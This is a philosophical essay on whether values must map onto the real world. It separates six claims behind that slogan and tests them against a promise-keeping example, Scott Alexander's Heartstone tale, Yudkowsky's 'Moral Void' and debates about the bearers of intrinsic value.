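# Must values map onto the real world?

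## What does it mean to say that values must map onto the real world?

Ethics is the study of what is good and what people ought to do, while metaethics studies what goodness and obligation themselves are. The idea that values must map onto the real world is common in both fields and in much ordinary talk about morality. It means roughly that whatever a person values must ultimately be about how the world turns out, even if only indirectly, and that values with no bearing on this would be empty. The idea contains at least six claims, though it is easily mistaken for one, and they differ enough that a philosopher can defend one while thinking another plainly false.

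A value system is whatever determines which things are better, worse, required or forbidden for someone who holds it. It may be a worked-out moral theory, a religious code or a person's unwritten sense of what matters. This definition covers both the right and the good, which philosophers often study separately. Hurka explains in *Value Theory* (2014) that a theory of the right applies only to actions that people voluntarily control, while a theory of value can apply to anything that happens. For example, the pain someone suffers in an unforeseeable accident may be bad even though nobody did wrong.

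### States of affairs, outcomes and final value

A state of affairs is a way things could be, such as "Ana is happy". It obtains when things really are that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *States of Affairs* gives two examples from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. One is the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar's being more than seven feet tall, which obtains. The other is the American politician Spiro Agnew's being president of Yale University, which does not obtain but could have.

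The same entry uses elementary probability to give a reason for talking about ways things are not. Two dice can land in thirty-six ways, two of which add up to eleven, so the chance of an eleven is 1/18. The calculation needs all thirty-six possibilities, though a single throw brings about only one. Talk of value also needs possibilities that aren't realized, since a person who hopes for peace or dreads a flood has an attitude to something that may never happen. In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein held that all states of affairs together exhaust what is possible, and that those that obtain make up the actual world. This gives "the real world" in the slogan a fairly definite sense.

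An outcome is the whole way the world goes if someone does a certain act. Philosophers disagree about whether the outcome includes the act itself or only what follows from it.

Some things are good only because of what they lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces value that does not derive from the value of anything else by asking why it is good to help people in need. One might answer that it is good for their needs to be met, and, if pressed, that meeting them brings those people pleasure. If asked what is good about their pleasure, one may only be able to reply that it just is. Final value is the value something has for its own sake, while instrumental value is the value it has as a means.

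Many writers say "intrinsic value" when they mean final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) separate the two, using "intrinsic value" for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. In Shelly Kagan's example, the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may have final value because of its history rather than its internal properties.

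### The shopper and the detective

The word "map" in the slogan is ambiguous, as an example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) shows. A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down whatever he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical, but the basket is supposed to match the shopper's list, while the detective's list is supposed to match the basket. If the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he puts margarine in the basket, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by crossing out "butter". If the detective writes "butter" when the basket holds margarine, the mistake is in his record.

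Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, and they commonly use it to tell beliefs from desires. A belief should change to match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire. Michael Smith has tried to explain this less metaphorically, by what the two states tend to do. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge tends to lose that belief when they look and see none. Someone who wants there to be milk in the fridge tends to keep wanting it when they see none, and to go and buy some.

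Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, doubt that direction of fit can define belief and desire. They describe a fair-weather fan who wants a football team to win only while it is winning, so her desire disappears when the team starts losing, much as a belief would disappear in the face of contrary evidence. Other people keep a belief even though they admit that appearances are against it. These cases are a real difficulty for anyone who hopes to explain what beliefs and desires are, but they don't undermine the contrast between a mistake in the record and a mistake in the performance, which is enough here.

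A map is supposed to match the world, so if it shows a bridge where there is none, the map is wrong. Values seem to work the other way, with the world supposed to match them. Someone who values honesty and finds herself among liars usually thinks the liars are falling short, not that she had the value wrong. But when she calls honesty good, she may also take herself to be reporting a truth, and that report could be mistaken, as a map can. So "values must map onto the world" might mean that values set a standard for the world to meet, or that judgements of value record something already there.

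### Ranking possible worlds

A possible world is a way everything could be, down to the last detail. Exactly one possible world is actual. In the simplest formal picture, a value system is an ordering of possible worlds. The notation w ≽ v means that world w is at least as good as world v. World w is better than v when w ≽ v holds and v ≽ w does not, and the two are equally good when both hold. If the ordering is precise enough, a function V can assign each world a number so that V(w) ≥ V(v) exactly when w ≽ v.

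*States of affairs and our connection with the good* (Tucker, 2024) traces the device to mid-twentieth-century attempts at a logic of intrinsic value. Some philosophers added to ordinary logic a connective meaning "is intrinsically better than". Others assumed a function from states of affairs to real numbers. Both groups applied these tools to single states of affairs, such as Lucy's being pleased. A possible world is the limiting case, a state of affairs that leaves nothing out.

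Suppose only two things can vary, whether Ana is happy and whether her neighbour is. That makes four possible worlds. The last two columns show two value systems, one in which everybody's happiness counts and one in which only Ana's does.

| World | Ana | Neighbour | V, if everybody counts | V, if only Ana counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | happy | happy | 2 | 1 |
| w2 | happy | unhappy | 1 | 1 |
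| w3 | unhappy | happy | 1 | 0 |
| w4 | unhappy | unhappy | 0 | 0 |

We can't tell from these columns which world is actual, and we need to know that as well as the numbers to know how well things are going. If w3 is actual, things are middling by the first system and as bad as they can get by the second. If Ana then cheers up, w1 correctly describes how things are, but no number in the table changes.

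This picture is deliberately crude. A real value system may leave some pairs of worlds unranked. It may also be agent-relative, in which case each person needs a separate ranking, because the order depends on whose act or relationship is in question. Duties are the hardest to fit into the picture. A system that forbids lying separates worlds in which nobody lies from worlds in which somebody does, but saying that the first are better is a further claim.

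### Ana's promise

The rest can be explained with one case. Ana's dying brother has kept diaries for most of his life, and he asks her to burn them unread after his death. She promises. Nobody else will ever know about the promise or the diaries. A week after he dies, Ana is in his flat with the diaries. She can burn them unread, or she can read them first and then burn them, which would leave the same ash.

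### Six claims in one slogan

Someone who tells Ana that her values must map onto the real world could mean any of the following.

- The *aboutness claim*: every value is directed at some way the world could be.
- The *realisation claim*: only what obtains or exists is actually good, and what someone merely describes is not.
- The *dependence claim*: two worlds alike in every non-evaluative fact are alike in value.
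- The *outcome claim*: all value, including the value of acts and rules, comes from the value of outcomes.
- The *experience claim*: nothing is good or bad unless it makes a difference to someone's experience.
- The *location claim*: values are themselves facts or properties found in the world.

The aboutness claim is the least demanding of these for Ana. Her loyalty to the promise is directed at a state of affairs, her burning the diaries unread, and this is true while the box is still shut and even if she gives in and reads every page. The usual argument for the slogan starts here, with the point that a value could not guide anyone if it favoured no course of action over any other. Some philosophers would still resist the aboutness claim. Tucker describes particularists, such as Elizabeth Anderson, as holding that the value of states of affairs can be reduced to the value of particular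 things such as persons. Ana might similarly say that she values her brother, and that burning the diaries matters because he matters.

The aboutness claim can hold even if the valued thing never happens. According to the realisation claim, a value is realised only when the world contains what it is a value of. The value of this promise is therefore realised once the diaries have burned unread, whether or not anyone knows. Until then the good is only possible, however vividly Ana pictures the fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value, Roderick Chisholm would ascribe value even to a state of affairs that does not obtain, such as everyone's being happy, while W. D. Ross would ascribe it only to those that do. Chisholm's view therefore fits the aboutness claim and conflicts with the realisation claim. Someone who thinks that goodness belongs to people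 and things can accept the realisation claim but reject the aboutness claim, holding that only people and things that exist are good and denying that value is at bottom directed at states of affairs.

For the dependence claim, which philosophers call supervenience, imagine a second world that duplicates Ana's in every non-evaluative respect: the same words at the bedside, the same thoughts in her head, the same fire. Then what she does cannot be admirable in one of the two and shabby in the other. If the worlds differ in value, some other difference must lie behind it, perhaps that in one of them she opened a volume and read for thirty seconds. The claim leaves open which differences count. A secret half-minute of reading is a non-evaluative fact like any other, and a value system may treat it as decisive or as nothing at all. (Why the claim should hold, if it does, is a matter of long debate.)

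According to the outcome claim, any value in Ana's keeping her word must come from how the world goes if she keeps it, compared with how it goes if she doesn't. The corresponding view about right and wrong is consequentialism. In the basic form the encyclopedia's entry describes, it holds that whether an act is right depends only on whether its consequences are intrinsically better than those of anything else the person could have done. The disagreement about what an outcome includes matters here. If an outcome includes the act, a defender of the outcome claim can count the broken promise as bad in itself. If it includes only what comes afterwards, the main difference left is what Ana will remember.

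Someone else may think that Ana must burn the diaries simply because she gave her word, whether or not the world is any better for it. This person rejects the outcome claim but can keep the three before it, since the duty still concerns a way the world could go, Ana either fulfils it or does not, and exact duplicates of her have exactly the same duties. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, describes a perennial worry that consequentialist theories cannot account for how strict the obligation to keep a promise seems. There are positions in between. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, examines a research programme that tries to accommodate such restrictions by letting the value of outcomes be agent-relative, so that Ana's breaking a promise could count for more in her own ranking of outcomes than in a stranger's.

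The experience claim is much more restrictive. Ana's brother is dead and, leaving aside an afterlife, cannot be hurt. Nobody else will ever know. Only Ana's experience can differ, through her guilt or relief and whatever the diaries would have made her feel. If she instead burns the wrong box and never finds out, and the diaries rot unread in the attic, everyone's experience is the same as if she had kept her promise. The experience claim therefore implies that the mix-up is neither good nor bad. Someone who rejects the claim can say it is a pity that the diaries were not burned as she promised.

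Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain bad, accept the experience claim. Someone who is not a hedonist can accept it too, for instance by thinking that understanding is good in itself as long as it makes some difference to how life feels to the person who has it. The outcome claim does not imply hedonism either. G. E. Moore was a consequentialist, but he found it absurd that a world containing only pleasure could be better than one with slightly less pleasure that also had knowledge, love and beauty.

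The five claims so far leave open what the goodness of keeping the promise is. Suppose Ana is right to burn the diaries unread. According to the location claim, her being right is a further fact or property in the world, as real as the box and the ash. Most moral philosophers before the twentieth century seem to have presupposed something like this about goodness, although Hobbes and Hume did not. Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer reject it because they think a person who calls something good is expressing a feeling about it, a little like cheering. On either view, Ana's resolve to burn the diaries is, in Anscombe's terms, a shopper's list. The location claim adds that her judgement "this is the right thing to do" is an entry in a detective's notebook, and could be wrong by failing to match the facts.

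An emotivist may rank all the possible worlds just as a believer in moral facts does, and strike the match just as quickly. She may even be a hedonist and a consequentialist, in which case she rejects only the location claim among the six. Someone who believes in strict duties and takes them to be facts accepts the location claim but rejects the outcome and experience claims. Both could still give Ana the same advice, the emotivist because reading the diaries would make Ana miserable and the believer in duties because Ana promised.

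## Why should a value have to make a difference to the world?

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the slogan its best-known popular form in his *Consequentialism FAQ* (2011), written for intelligent readers with little background in philosophy. He says that morality lives in the world, meaning that it ought to make a difference to real life, and he expects most people to feel this already. He adds a second intuition, that other people have some value, and argues that only consequentialism satisfies both. But many people who would agree that morality lives in the world also think that a person must keep a promise whether or not any good comes of it.

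### The Heartstone

Alexander illustrates the principle with a fairy tale. Arepo, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, has reposted its opening. A monster called Hrogmorph, Slayer of Men, lives in a cave inside a mountain and has a huge ruby, the Heartstone, in his chest. According to legend, whoever wears the ruby is immune from the moral law, so nothing the wearer does counts as even the mildest sin.

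Suppose someone kills Hrogmorph, puts on the ruby and burns a village's grain. The villagers starve, just as they would have without the ruby. Alexander reasons that if morality were only a metaphysical rule, the ruby's magic should cancel the rule and make morality irrelevant. Yet he concludes that the ruby is worthless, and that no conceivable experiment could distinguish it from a fake. Anyone who cared about the villagers before has the same reasons to care now.

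In Alexander's second example, a mathematician proves by logic that it is moral to wear green on Saturdays, although this benefits nobody and wearing another colour hurts nobody. The proof seems correct, but Alexander expects his readers to suspect a trick and keep dressing as they please. Supposedly, the ruby removes a moral rule and the proof adds one, and neither changes anything else.

The fairy tale works best as a defence of the dependence claim, that two worlds alike in every non-evaluative fact are alike in value. A man who burns the grain while wearing a perfect fake of the Heartstone does something terrible, while a man who burns it wearing the real one supposedly does nothing wrong, even though the two burnings match in every non-evaluative respect. This is hard to take seriously even if we grant that the ruby is magic, because we can't see what the magic would do.

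However, a difference can be real even if no experiment can detect it. If Ana reads the diaries and then burns them, no later test on the ash will show that she read them, but she still did. The Heartstone has a worse problem, because there is no difference to detect.

Among people who believe in strict duties, the tale is a problem mainly for those who think that wrongness consists only in a decree, because a decree can contain exemptions. Someone who thinks the man wrongs the villagers by destroying what is theirs will point out that he does so even when he wears the ruby. Those who believe in the decree can also reply that if God really has excused whoever wears the ruby, that is a further fact about the world with the real stone in it, so the two burnings are no longer alike, though we might still wonder why anybody should care about the exemption.

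### When the light goes out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, raises roughly this question in *The Moral Void* (2008). He thinks many people picture morality as a great light in the sky, shining on them from outside, and he imagines switching it off. If a child were stuck on the train tracks, you would probably still drag the child off, even with no moral justification for doing so. But someone who thinks morality consists in spreading one's genes as widely as possible would have no reason to carry on. Doing so wouldn't help anyone, and Yudkowsky doubts that donating so much sperm or so many eggs would be much fun.

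He then imagines the opposite case, in which the light is on and turns out to be horrible. Suppose there is a stone tablet somewhere in the fabric of the universe, and it says that pain is good. Yudkowsky asks what you would have wished the tablet to say, and suggests that you might simply do that. (His own positive view is roughly that morality is logic applied to physics, as he explains in *By Which It May Be Judged*.)

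Yudkowsky's evidence that people do defer to tablets is a study from 1966. The Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin told 1,066 schoolchildren, aged eight to fourteen, the biblical story of Joshua's army killing everyone in Jericho, and asked whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly. Sixty-six per cent approved, 8 per cent partly disapproved and 26 per cent disapproved totally. Another 168 children heard the same story about a General Lin in a Chinese kingdom three thousand years ago. Only 7 per cent of them approved, and 75 per cent disapproved totally. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that the word "God" can stop people using their moral judgement. It may be, but the children probably also knew Joshua as a hero and had never heard of General Lin, so some of the approval could have been loyalty to Joshua.

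The child on the tracks is better evidence, because readers can test it on themselves. It suggests that many of our concerns are directly about the world and don't depend on first judging them to be moral. Philosophy Now's *An Amoral Manifesto Part II* makes a similar point about people who have given up on morality. Such a person acts only on her desires, but a desire can be for anything, and she may want her neighbour's welfare so much that she would sacrifice herself for it.

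One of Yudkowsky's readers disagreed. If the tablet said that pain is good, this reader would conclude that the intuition against pain had been wrong, since "morality" means following the tablet. The reader also objected that writing one's own tablet doesn't solve the problem, because a psychopath could write one too. This second objection is strong. We can learn what we care about by imagining the light going out, but a cruel person could learn in the same way that he cares about cruelty, and the exercise wouldn't show whether either of us is right.

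The test also helps consequentialists less than they might hope. Suppose Ana, in her brother's flat, knows that no moral law requires her to keep promises. I expect many people in her place would still burn the diaries unread, simply because he asked and they said yes. People can care about keeping promises to the dead without a moral law that requires it, just as they can care about rescuing children.

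### Rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a related charge half a century before Alexander. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) defended the "extreme" utilitarian, who judges each act by its own consequences, against the "restricted" one. Restricted utilitarians hold that people should follow rules that work well in the great majority of cases, even when breaking the rule would have a better result. Smart thought this untenable and called it rule worship.

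Suppose Ana learns that one of the diaries records where her brother buried some drums of pesticide, which are now leaking towards a neighbour's well. If she still burns it unread because she promised to, she lets the neighbour fall ill for the sake of a rule, and "worship" seems a fair word for that. Many believers in strict duties would tell her to open the diary, because they think consequences also matter.

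In the original case, nobody falls ill. Reading the diaries would satisfy Ana's curiosity but prevent no misery, so the charge is much weaker. Smart himself limited the charge. In the later *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, he says that deontological principles, which require or forbid some acts whatever their results, must lead to avoidable misery in some possible cases. But he attributes only some of these cases to confusion or "rule worship". In the most attractive forms of deontological ethics, he says, the conflict with preventing misery comes from a principle of justice or fairness, and he treats that as a separate matter.

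The charge of rule worship is strongest against the restricted utilitarian, who values a rule for its results but clings to it when the results are bad. Someone who never valued the rule for its results isn't inconsistent in this way. Anyone who calls her a rule worshipper is already assuming that results are the point of the rule.

Some people defend rigid rules on grounds Smart could accept. Vladimir_M, a commenter on the *Consequentialism FAQ*, argues that organised society depends on Schelling points, boundaries that people respect because each expects the others to. The most serious is the ban on unprovoked deadly assault. If people crossed it whenever they calculated that the benefits outweighed the harms, nobody could relax around anyone else. Alexander replies that this is an argument from consequences. He seems right, so a person can follow rules very strictly while fully accepting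 the outcome claim.

### The argument in steps

The argument behind these examples goes roughly as follows.

1. A value system has to favour some things over others, or it could not guide anyone who held it.
2. It can do this only by distinguishing between ways the world could be.
3. So every value concerns some way the world could be. (This is the aboutness claim.)
4. If one world is better than another, something makes it better, and that must include some non-evaluative difference between them.
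5. So two worlds alike in every non-evaluative fact are alike in value. (This is the dependence claim.)
6. The only differences that bear on the value of an act or a rule are differences in how good its outcome is.
7. So all value, including the value of acts and rules, comes from the value of outcomes. (This is the outcome claim.)

The first premise is true of most things we would call values, provided "guide" covers more than action. A historian may regret that a library burned down two thousand years ago, and her values guide that regret even though she can do nothing about the fire. The premise does exclude a system on which every possible world is equally good, so that V(w) is the same number for every w. Someone could believe this, but a value with no bearing on the world is empty in the sense that it would give him no reason to hope for one thing over another, or to get out of the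 way of a train.

Particularists may object to premise 2 because they think Ana values her brother, not a state of affairs. But valuing him can affect what she does or feels only if it favours some ways of treating him or his memory, and her treating him in one of those ways is a state of affairs. So the argument supports a modest version of the aboutness claim, that every value bears on how the world could be, but doesn't settle what the value is ultimately a value of.

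These steps admit many values that Alexander wants to exclude, including the rule about wearing green on Saturdays. That rule favours worlds with green shirts over worlds with blue ones, and the colour of a shirt is a fact about the world. But the rule benefits no one, which is the feature Alexander stresses when he describes it. His principle therefore combines two claims, that a value must concern the world and that only certain facts about the world, such as who benefits and who suffers, are worth caring about. The second claim may well be true, but it needs a separate defence.

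The Heartstone illustrates Premise 4. Anyone who denies the premise has to say that one of two identical burnings is wrong and the other is not, and that there is no reason for this, since any reason would be a difference between them. An opponent can accept that as a brute fact. They might say that moral laws vary between possible worlds, so that pain is bad in this world and good in another that is otherwise the same. The tale doesn't prove this impossible. But it is a lot to accept, and believers in duties have no special reason to accept it, because their duties also rest on facts such as who promised what.

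### The missing premise

One example shows that step 5 does not lead to step 7 by itself. In two imaginary worlds, Ana reads the diaries and then burns them. In the first, she had promised her brother not to read them. In the second, he died before he could ask, and Ana, exhausted at his bedside, dreamt the conversation and believed it was real. From the moment she opens the first volume, the two worlds match exactly, including what she remembers and how guilty she feels.

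Someone who believes in duties can say that Ana breaks a promise in the first world but only thinks she does in the second, and that her brother has a complaint only in the first. This is consistent with the dependence claim, because the worlds differ in a non-evaluative fact, which is what Ana and her brother said to each other. Someone who judges an act only by what happens after it must treat the two cases alike.

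In symbols, let N(w) be the complete non-evaluative description of a world w, past, present and future. The dependence claim requires only that if N(w) = N(v), then whatever is right or good in w is equally right or good in v. Both of the following rules meet this condition:

- an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome;
- an act is right if it breaks no promise.

N(w) determines whether Ana made a promise and whether she broke it. The first rule also needs a ranking of outcomes, but as long as that ranking depends only on N, the two rules do not differ in this respect.

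The LessWrong essay *Deontology for Consequentialists* lists facts that deontologists look to, including earlier promises and vows, what the agent knew or should have known, what she intended, what sort of act it was, and the rights of the people it affects. Nearly all of these facts concern the time before or during the act, whereas a consequentialist judges an act by what comes afterwards. In the essay's running joke, someone won't lie because voices in his head told him not to. He is an odd kind of deontologist if he obeys simply because they said so, but a consequentialist if he obeys to stop them from blowing up Santa's workshop.

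A consequentialist may respond by counting the act as part of its outcome, so that the broken promise makes the first world worse. This makes premise 6 much easier to accept but much less interesting, since a duty can then be redescribed as a feature of outcomes (whether this loses anything is a further dispute). If the outcome includes only what follows the act, premise 6 is interesting but needs an argument.

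Alexander supplies something like the missing premise. A commenter quotes a passage from the FAQ that treats what is right and what is good as either the same idea or directly connected. Another commenter objects that the same account of what is good can go with different accounts of what people must do. One might require people to bring about the best outcome they can, and another only a good enough one. Alexander put the passage on his list of things to change.

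According to DarlBundren, in *Scott Alexander on the distinction between axiology and morality*, Alexander himself later separated axiology, which concerns what is good, from morality, which concerns how to be good. In axiology, there is little difference between murdering someone and failing to donate the money that would save a child's life. Morality distinguishes them sharply, because refraining from murder is obligatory and donating is not. *The Ethics of Scott Alexander*, a chronological guide to his writings, describes him as still a utilitarian in theory who had begun exploring whether contractualism, which grounds morality in agreements between people, could give ethics a firmer basis. This does not refute the FAQ, but it suggests that getting from what is good to what is right was harder than it seemed in 2011.

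### Three disputes about the argument

The most direct challenge to Alexander in the thread concerns using people as means. In a standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. Deontologists may object to pushing him because it uses him as a tool, or because killing is worse than letting die. A commenter points out that Alexander treats deontologists as if they only wanted to keep their hands clean, and asks why their actual concerns aren't also about the world. Alexander replies that, by common sense, these concerns don't seem to be about states of the world, and that he isn't sure what further argument is possible or needed.

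This is the weakest part of his defence. That one person pushed another off a bridge is a state of affairs, and a camera could record it. The pusher's intention is harder to record, but it is a fact about him, as his pain would be. Alexander seems to mean the situation once everything is over, with one person dead or five. Another commenter asked him when we are supposed to evaluate "the state of the world". If the world includes how people came to die, his principle is plausible and leaves room for the deontologist. The principle excludes the deontologist if only who is dead at the end counts, but then it is no longer something that everybody already believes.

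A related objection is that the man with the ruby wrongs the villagers as well as starving them, which the Heartstone story leaves out. Likewise, if Ana reads the diaries, she wrongs her brother, even if he can't suffer from it. A consequentialist will probably reply that a wrong with no loss to anyone is just another metaphysical rule, like green shirts on Saturdays. But the mathematician's rule is arbitrary, whereas Ana's brother asked her for something and she agreed to it, so we can say who has the complaint and what it is about. The principle that morality must concern the real world doesn't settle whether someone can have a complaint without being worse off in experience.

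The argument may also assume what it sets out to prove. One commenter reverses the example of the mathematician. Suppose a consequentialist proves mathematically that someone should torture you a bit, because it would slightly increase total human happiness. You could accept the conclusion, or you could say that the proof has something to do with the world but isn't moral, because the end doesn't justify the means. If we may reject the proof about green shirts because it seems silly, it is unclear why we may not reject this one because it seems monstrous.

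Alexander answers similar examples by saying that particular convictions can give way to deeper principles. He can imagine circumstances in which he would accept even gladiatorial games, and he would drop an intuition against something if the consequentialist case for it held up on reflection. This is a respectable way of doing ethics, but it may also require giving up a principle that conflicts with enough firm convictions. *The Ethics of Scott Alexander* reproduces a 2013 comment in which Alexander says he had once expected to derive an elegant moral system from the single word "utilitarianism", but found that he had to enter all his moral intuitions by hand.

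The charge of circularity is fair if the argument is read as a proof of the outcome claim, but less fair to what Alexander was trying to do. He says in the thread that he was writing for people who dismiss consequentialist ideas by definition because they think consequences don't matter. The Heartstone gives such people a reason to reconsider that doesn't presuppose consequentialism. They do exist, although most serious defenders of duties are not among them.

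### Does the thing valued have to affect the person who values it?

A commenter in a different LessWrong thread defends a much stronger requirement. On this view, value is a relation between a thing and whoever values it, and real value, as opposed to fictional value, can come only from the thing's causal influence on that person. The commenter argues that we should value things more the more closely they are causally connected to us, so it would be irrational to care as much about someone outside the observable universe as about a family member. The commenter also asks how something with no causal influence on a person could affect that person's quality of life.

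Perhaps it couldn't, but that question is about what is good for me, while the claim was about what I can value. An engineer who seals radioactive waste so that it won't leak for ten thousand years may care a great deal about the people who will live nearby long after she dies. They will never affect her, since causes don't run backwards in time, but it would be strange to conclude that their health has only fictional value for her. Her *idea* of these people does affect her now, as the commenter might reply, but the idea of a character in a novel can affect her too, and the requirement was supposed to separate real things from fictional ones.

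There is a more sensible thought nearby, which is that we should put our efforts where they can do some good. It concerns influence in the other direction, from the valuer to the thing valued. Another participant in the thread pointed out that ordinary decision theory already takes care of this. The expected value of an act *a* is

E(U | a) = Σ U(x) · P(x | a),

where the sum runs over the possible results x, U(x) is how good each result is, and P(x | a) is how likely it is if one does *a*. If something is beyond your reach, your choice makes no difference to its probability, so it makes no difference to which act comes out best. To shrink U(x) as well, because x is far away, counts the same distance twice.

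Suppose you can send medicine either to one neighbour, with a 90 per cent chance that it arrives, or to five strangers abroad, with a 30 per cent chance that it reaches all of them and a 70 per cent chance that it reaches none. If each recovery counts as 1, the neighbour's parcel has an expected value of 0.9 and the strangers' parcel 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If you divide the value of each stranger's recovery by three because they are distant, the second figure falls to 0.5 and the neighbour's parcel has the higher expected value. But the 30 per cent already accounts for the difficulty of reaching the strangers, and their recovery, if it happens, is no smaller because it was hard to bring about.

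If you care more about your neighbour for other reasons, such as friendship, U itself should reflect that. If you cannot help someone at all, for example because they are suffering in a galaxy no signal from Earth can reach, no action follows from the formula. That doesn't mean the suffering isn't bad, or that you would be confused to wish it would stop.

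## When is a value realised and not merely described?

The formula for expected value assigns a number to every possible result, including those that never happen. The five strangers' recovery counts as 5 even if the parcel of medicine gets lost and nobody recovers. The 5 measured something, but the world is no better. Similarly, "everyone is happy" describes something good that is not the case, so it is puzzling whether anything there is actually good.

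Philosophers approach this puzzle by asking what the bearers of value are, meaning what kind of thing is good when something is good. The answer affects what it takes to realise a value.

Suppose a country's constitution gives everyone the right to a fair trial before an impartial judge, and children learn about this right at school. But judges sell their verdicts, and a farmer loses his field because his neighbour paid more than he could. There is very little justice in this country, even though its constitution describes it well. It is harder than it looks to say what is missing.

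### Good states of affairs that do not obtain

Chisholm held that the bearers of value are states of affairs, which he took to be abstract. As Tucker explains the view, a state of affairs resembles a proposition. It exists necessarily, has no place or date, and causes nothing. The state of affairs that every trial in Tomas's country is fair would therefore exist even if the country did not, and the judges can affect only whether it obtains.

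One reason for this view is that we need to compare things that don't happen. In an example from Ralph Wedgwood, whom Tucker quotes, Chris's living to 85 in good health is better than his dying at 55. At most one of these can happen, yet the comparison is true now, and Wedgwood thinks that both must exist for it to be true. Chisholm's account of value gives another reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to explain a state's intrinsic value by the attitude it would be fitting to have if one contemplated it as such, leaving aside its circumstances and consequences. Tomas can contemplate fair courts while standing at the edge of his lost field, and he is right to favour them.

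W. D. Ross raised the best-known objection. Suppose that everyone's being happy would be intrinsically good if it obtained. On the traditional understanding, which comes from Moore, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself. But the same state of affairs obtains in some possible worlds and not in others, so obtaining is not part of what it is like in itself. If it is good where it obtains, then it is also good where it doesn't, so everyone's being happy is good right now, even though not everyone is happy. Yet "it is good that everyone is happy" implies that everyone is happy.

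By the same reasoning, the state of affairs that every trial is fair is as good in Tomas's country as in a country with honest judges. A follower of Chisholm can add that it obtains only in the second country, but whether it obtains is all that matters to Tomas.

Tucker replies to Wedgwood that we can compare the value Chris's long life *would* have with the value his early death would have, without holding that either has any value yet. This seems right, and it requires us to give up very little. We can read a ranking of possible worlds in the same way, as ordering them by how good each would be if it were actual. One could instead defend Chisholm's view by giving up Moore's principle and letting a state's value depend on whether it obtains, though Tucker expects few of Chisholm's allies to want this.

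Part of the disagreement may come from two uses of the word "good". It can mean "worth favouring", as fair courts are even in a country that has none. It can also refer to the goods a country actually has. Chisholm's account fits the first use, while the realisation claim, that only what obtains or exists is actually good, concerns the second.

### From facts to concrete states

Lemos (1994), in *The bearers of intrinsic value*, defends the view that facts, meaning states of affairs that obtain, have intrinsic value. On this view, properties have none, and neither do states of affairs that do not obtain. As Tucker remarks, perfect justice is little comfort if nothing ever has it. People say things like "justice is good" and "pain is bad", which seems to give value to properties themselves, but A. C. Ewing took calling a characteristic good to mean that the things that have it are to that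 extent good.

Lemos's view gives the right result for Tomas. That every trial is fair is not a fact, so it isn't good, whatever the constitution contains. However, if a fact is just an abstract state that happens to obtain, its goodness still depends on its obtaining, and Ross's objection started from the premise that intrinsic value can't depend on this. (Tucker notes that the best interpretation of Lemos's position is controversial.)

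Michael Zimmerman avoids the difficulty by taking the bearers of value to be concrete states of individuals, such as Lucy's being pleased, understood as something that happens to Lucy. If Lucy isn't pleased, there is no such state, not even an unrealised one. Tucker defends a closely related view, on which the bearers are concrete facts made up of particular things and their properties. Such facts have places and dates, and people can bring them about.

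Tucker has a good argument for looking at concrete cases. "Everyone is happy" would be true of a world with one contented inhabitant and of a world with billions, but the second seems better. Since the general description is the same, the value must come from the particular people and how they are. The point is even clearer for the courts. In standard logic, "every trial is fair" is true if there are no trials, so the government could make it true by closing the courts, without giving anybody justice.

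He also points out that abstract states represent things. A painting of a drab street can be worth more than the street, because the painter has added style or a point of view. But the abstract state that Lucy is pleased adds nothing like this to her pleasure, so it would be odd if the abstract state had intrinsic value and the pleasure had none.

Concrete bearers have to be fairly specific, though. Torbjörn Tännsjö takes them to be events, and on the usual version of that view, whatever happens at the same place and time is the same event. Suppose a judge convicts a guilty man because the victim's brother has paid for a conviction. Convicting the man and selling the verdict are then one event, but we want to say it was good that the man was convicted and bad that the judge sold the verdict. Tucker can distinguish facts by the properties in them, so he can count the conviction and the sale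 as two facts.

It is harder to say how an absence realises a value. Much of what the constitution requires is the absence of something, such as secret trials or torture in the cells. Tucker does not believe in negative facts, and Zimmerman argues that negative states have no intrinsic value. On their views, a country without torture lacks an evil but does not have an extra good for that reason. It is still better than a neighbour that has torturers. Some values are therefore realised by the world not containing something, and the realisation claim has to allow for this.

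### Lincoln's pen

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that objects and people can also have final value. Their case rests partly on examples like the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan (1998) argued that even a thing's usefulness might be part of what makes it valuable for its own sake. The pen was useful in freeing people, and this may give it a value that outlasts the signing.

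Ross would assign the value to a fact rather than to the pen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value applies his view to a similar example from Christine Korsgaard, a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Any intrinsic value would belong to a fact, such as the fact that the pan plays a certain role in our lives, and the pan would be good only because of its relation to that fact. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen hold the reverse, that the states involving such an object derive whatever value they have from the object.

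A fire in the museum helps to test the two views. If the pen burns, it is still a fact that Lincoln signed the Proclamation with it. If all the value lay in that fact, the fire would destroy nothing of value, and the curators would be mistaken to grieve. Ross could reply that the valuable fact is that a pen with this history *still exists*, which is no longer true once the pen burns. The reply works, but it relies on the pen's survival, which raises the question of why that should matter if the pen doesn't.

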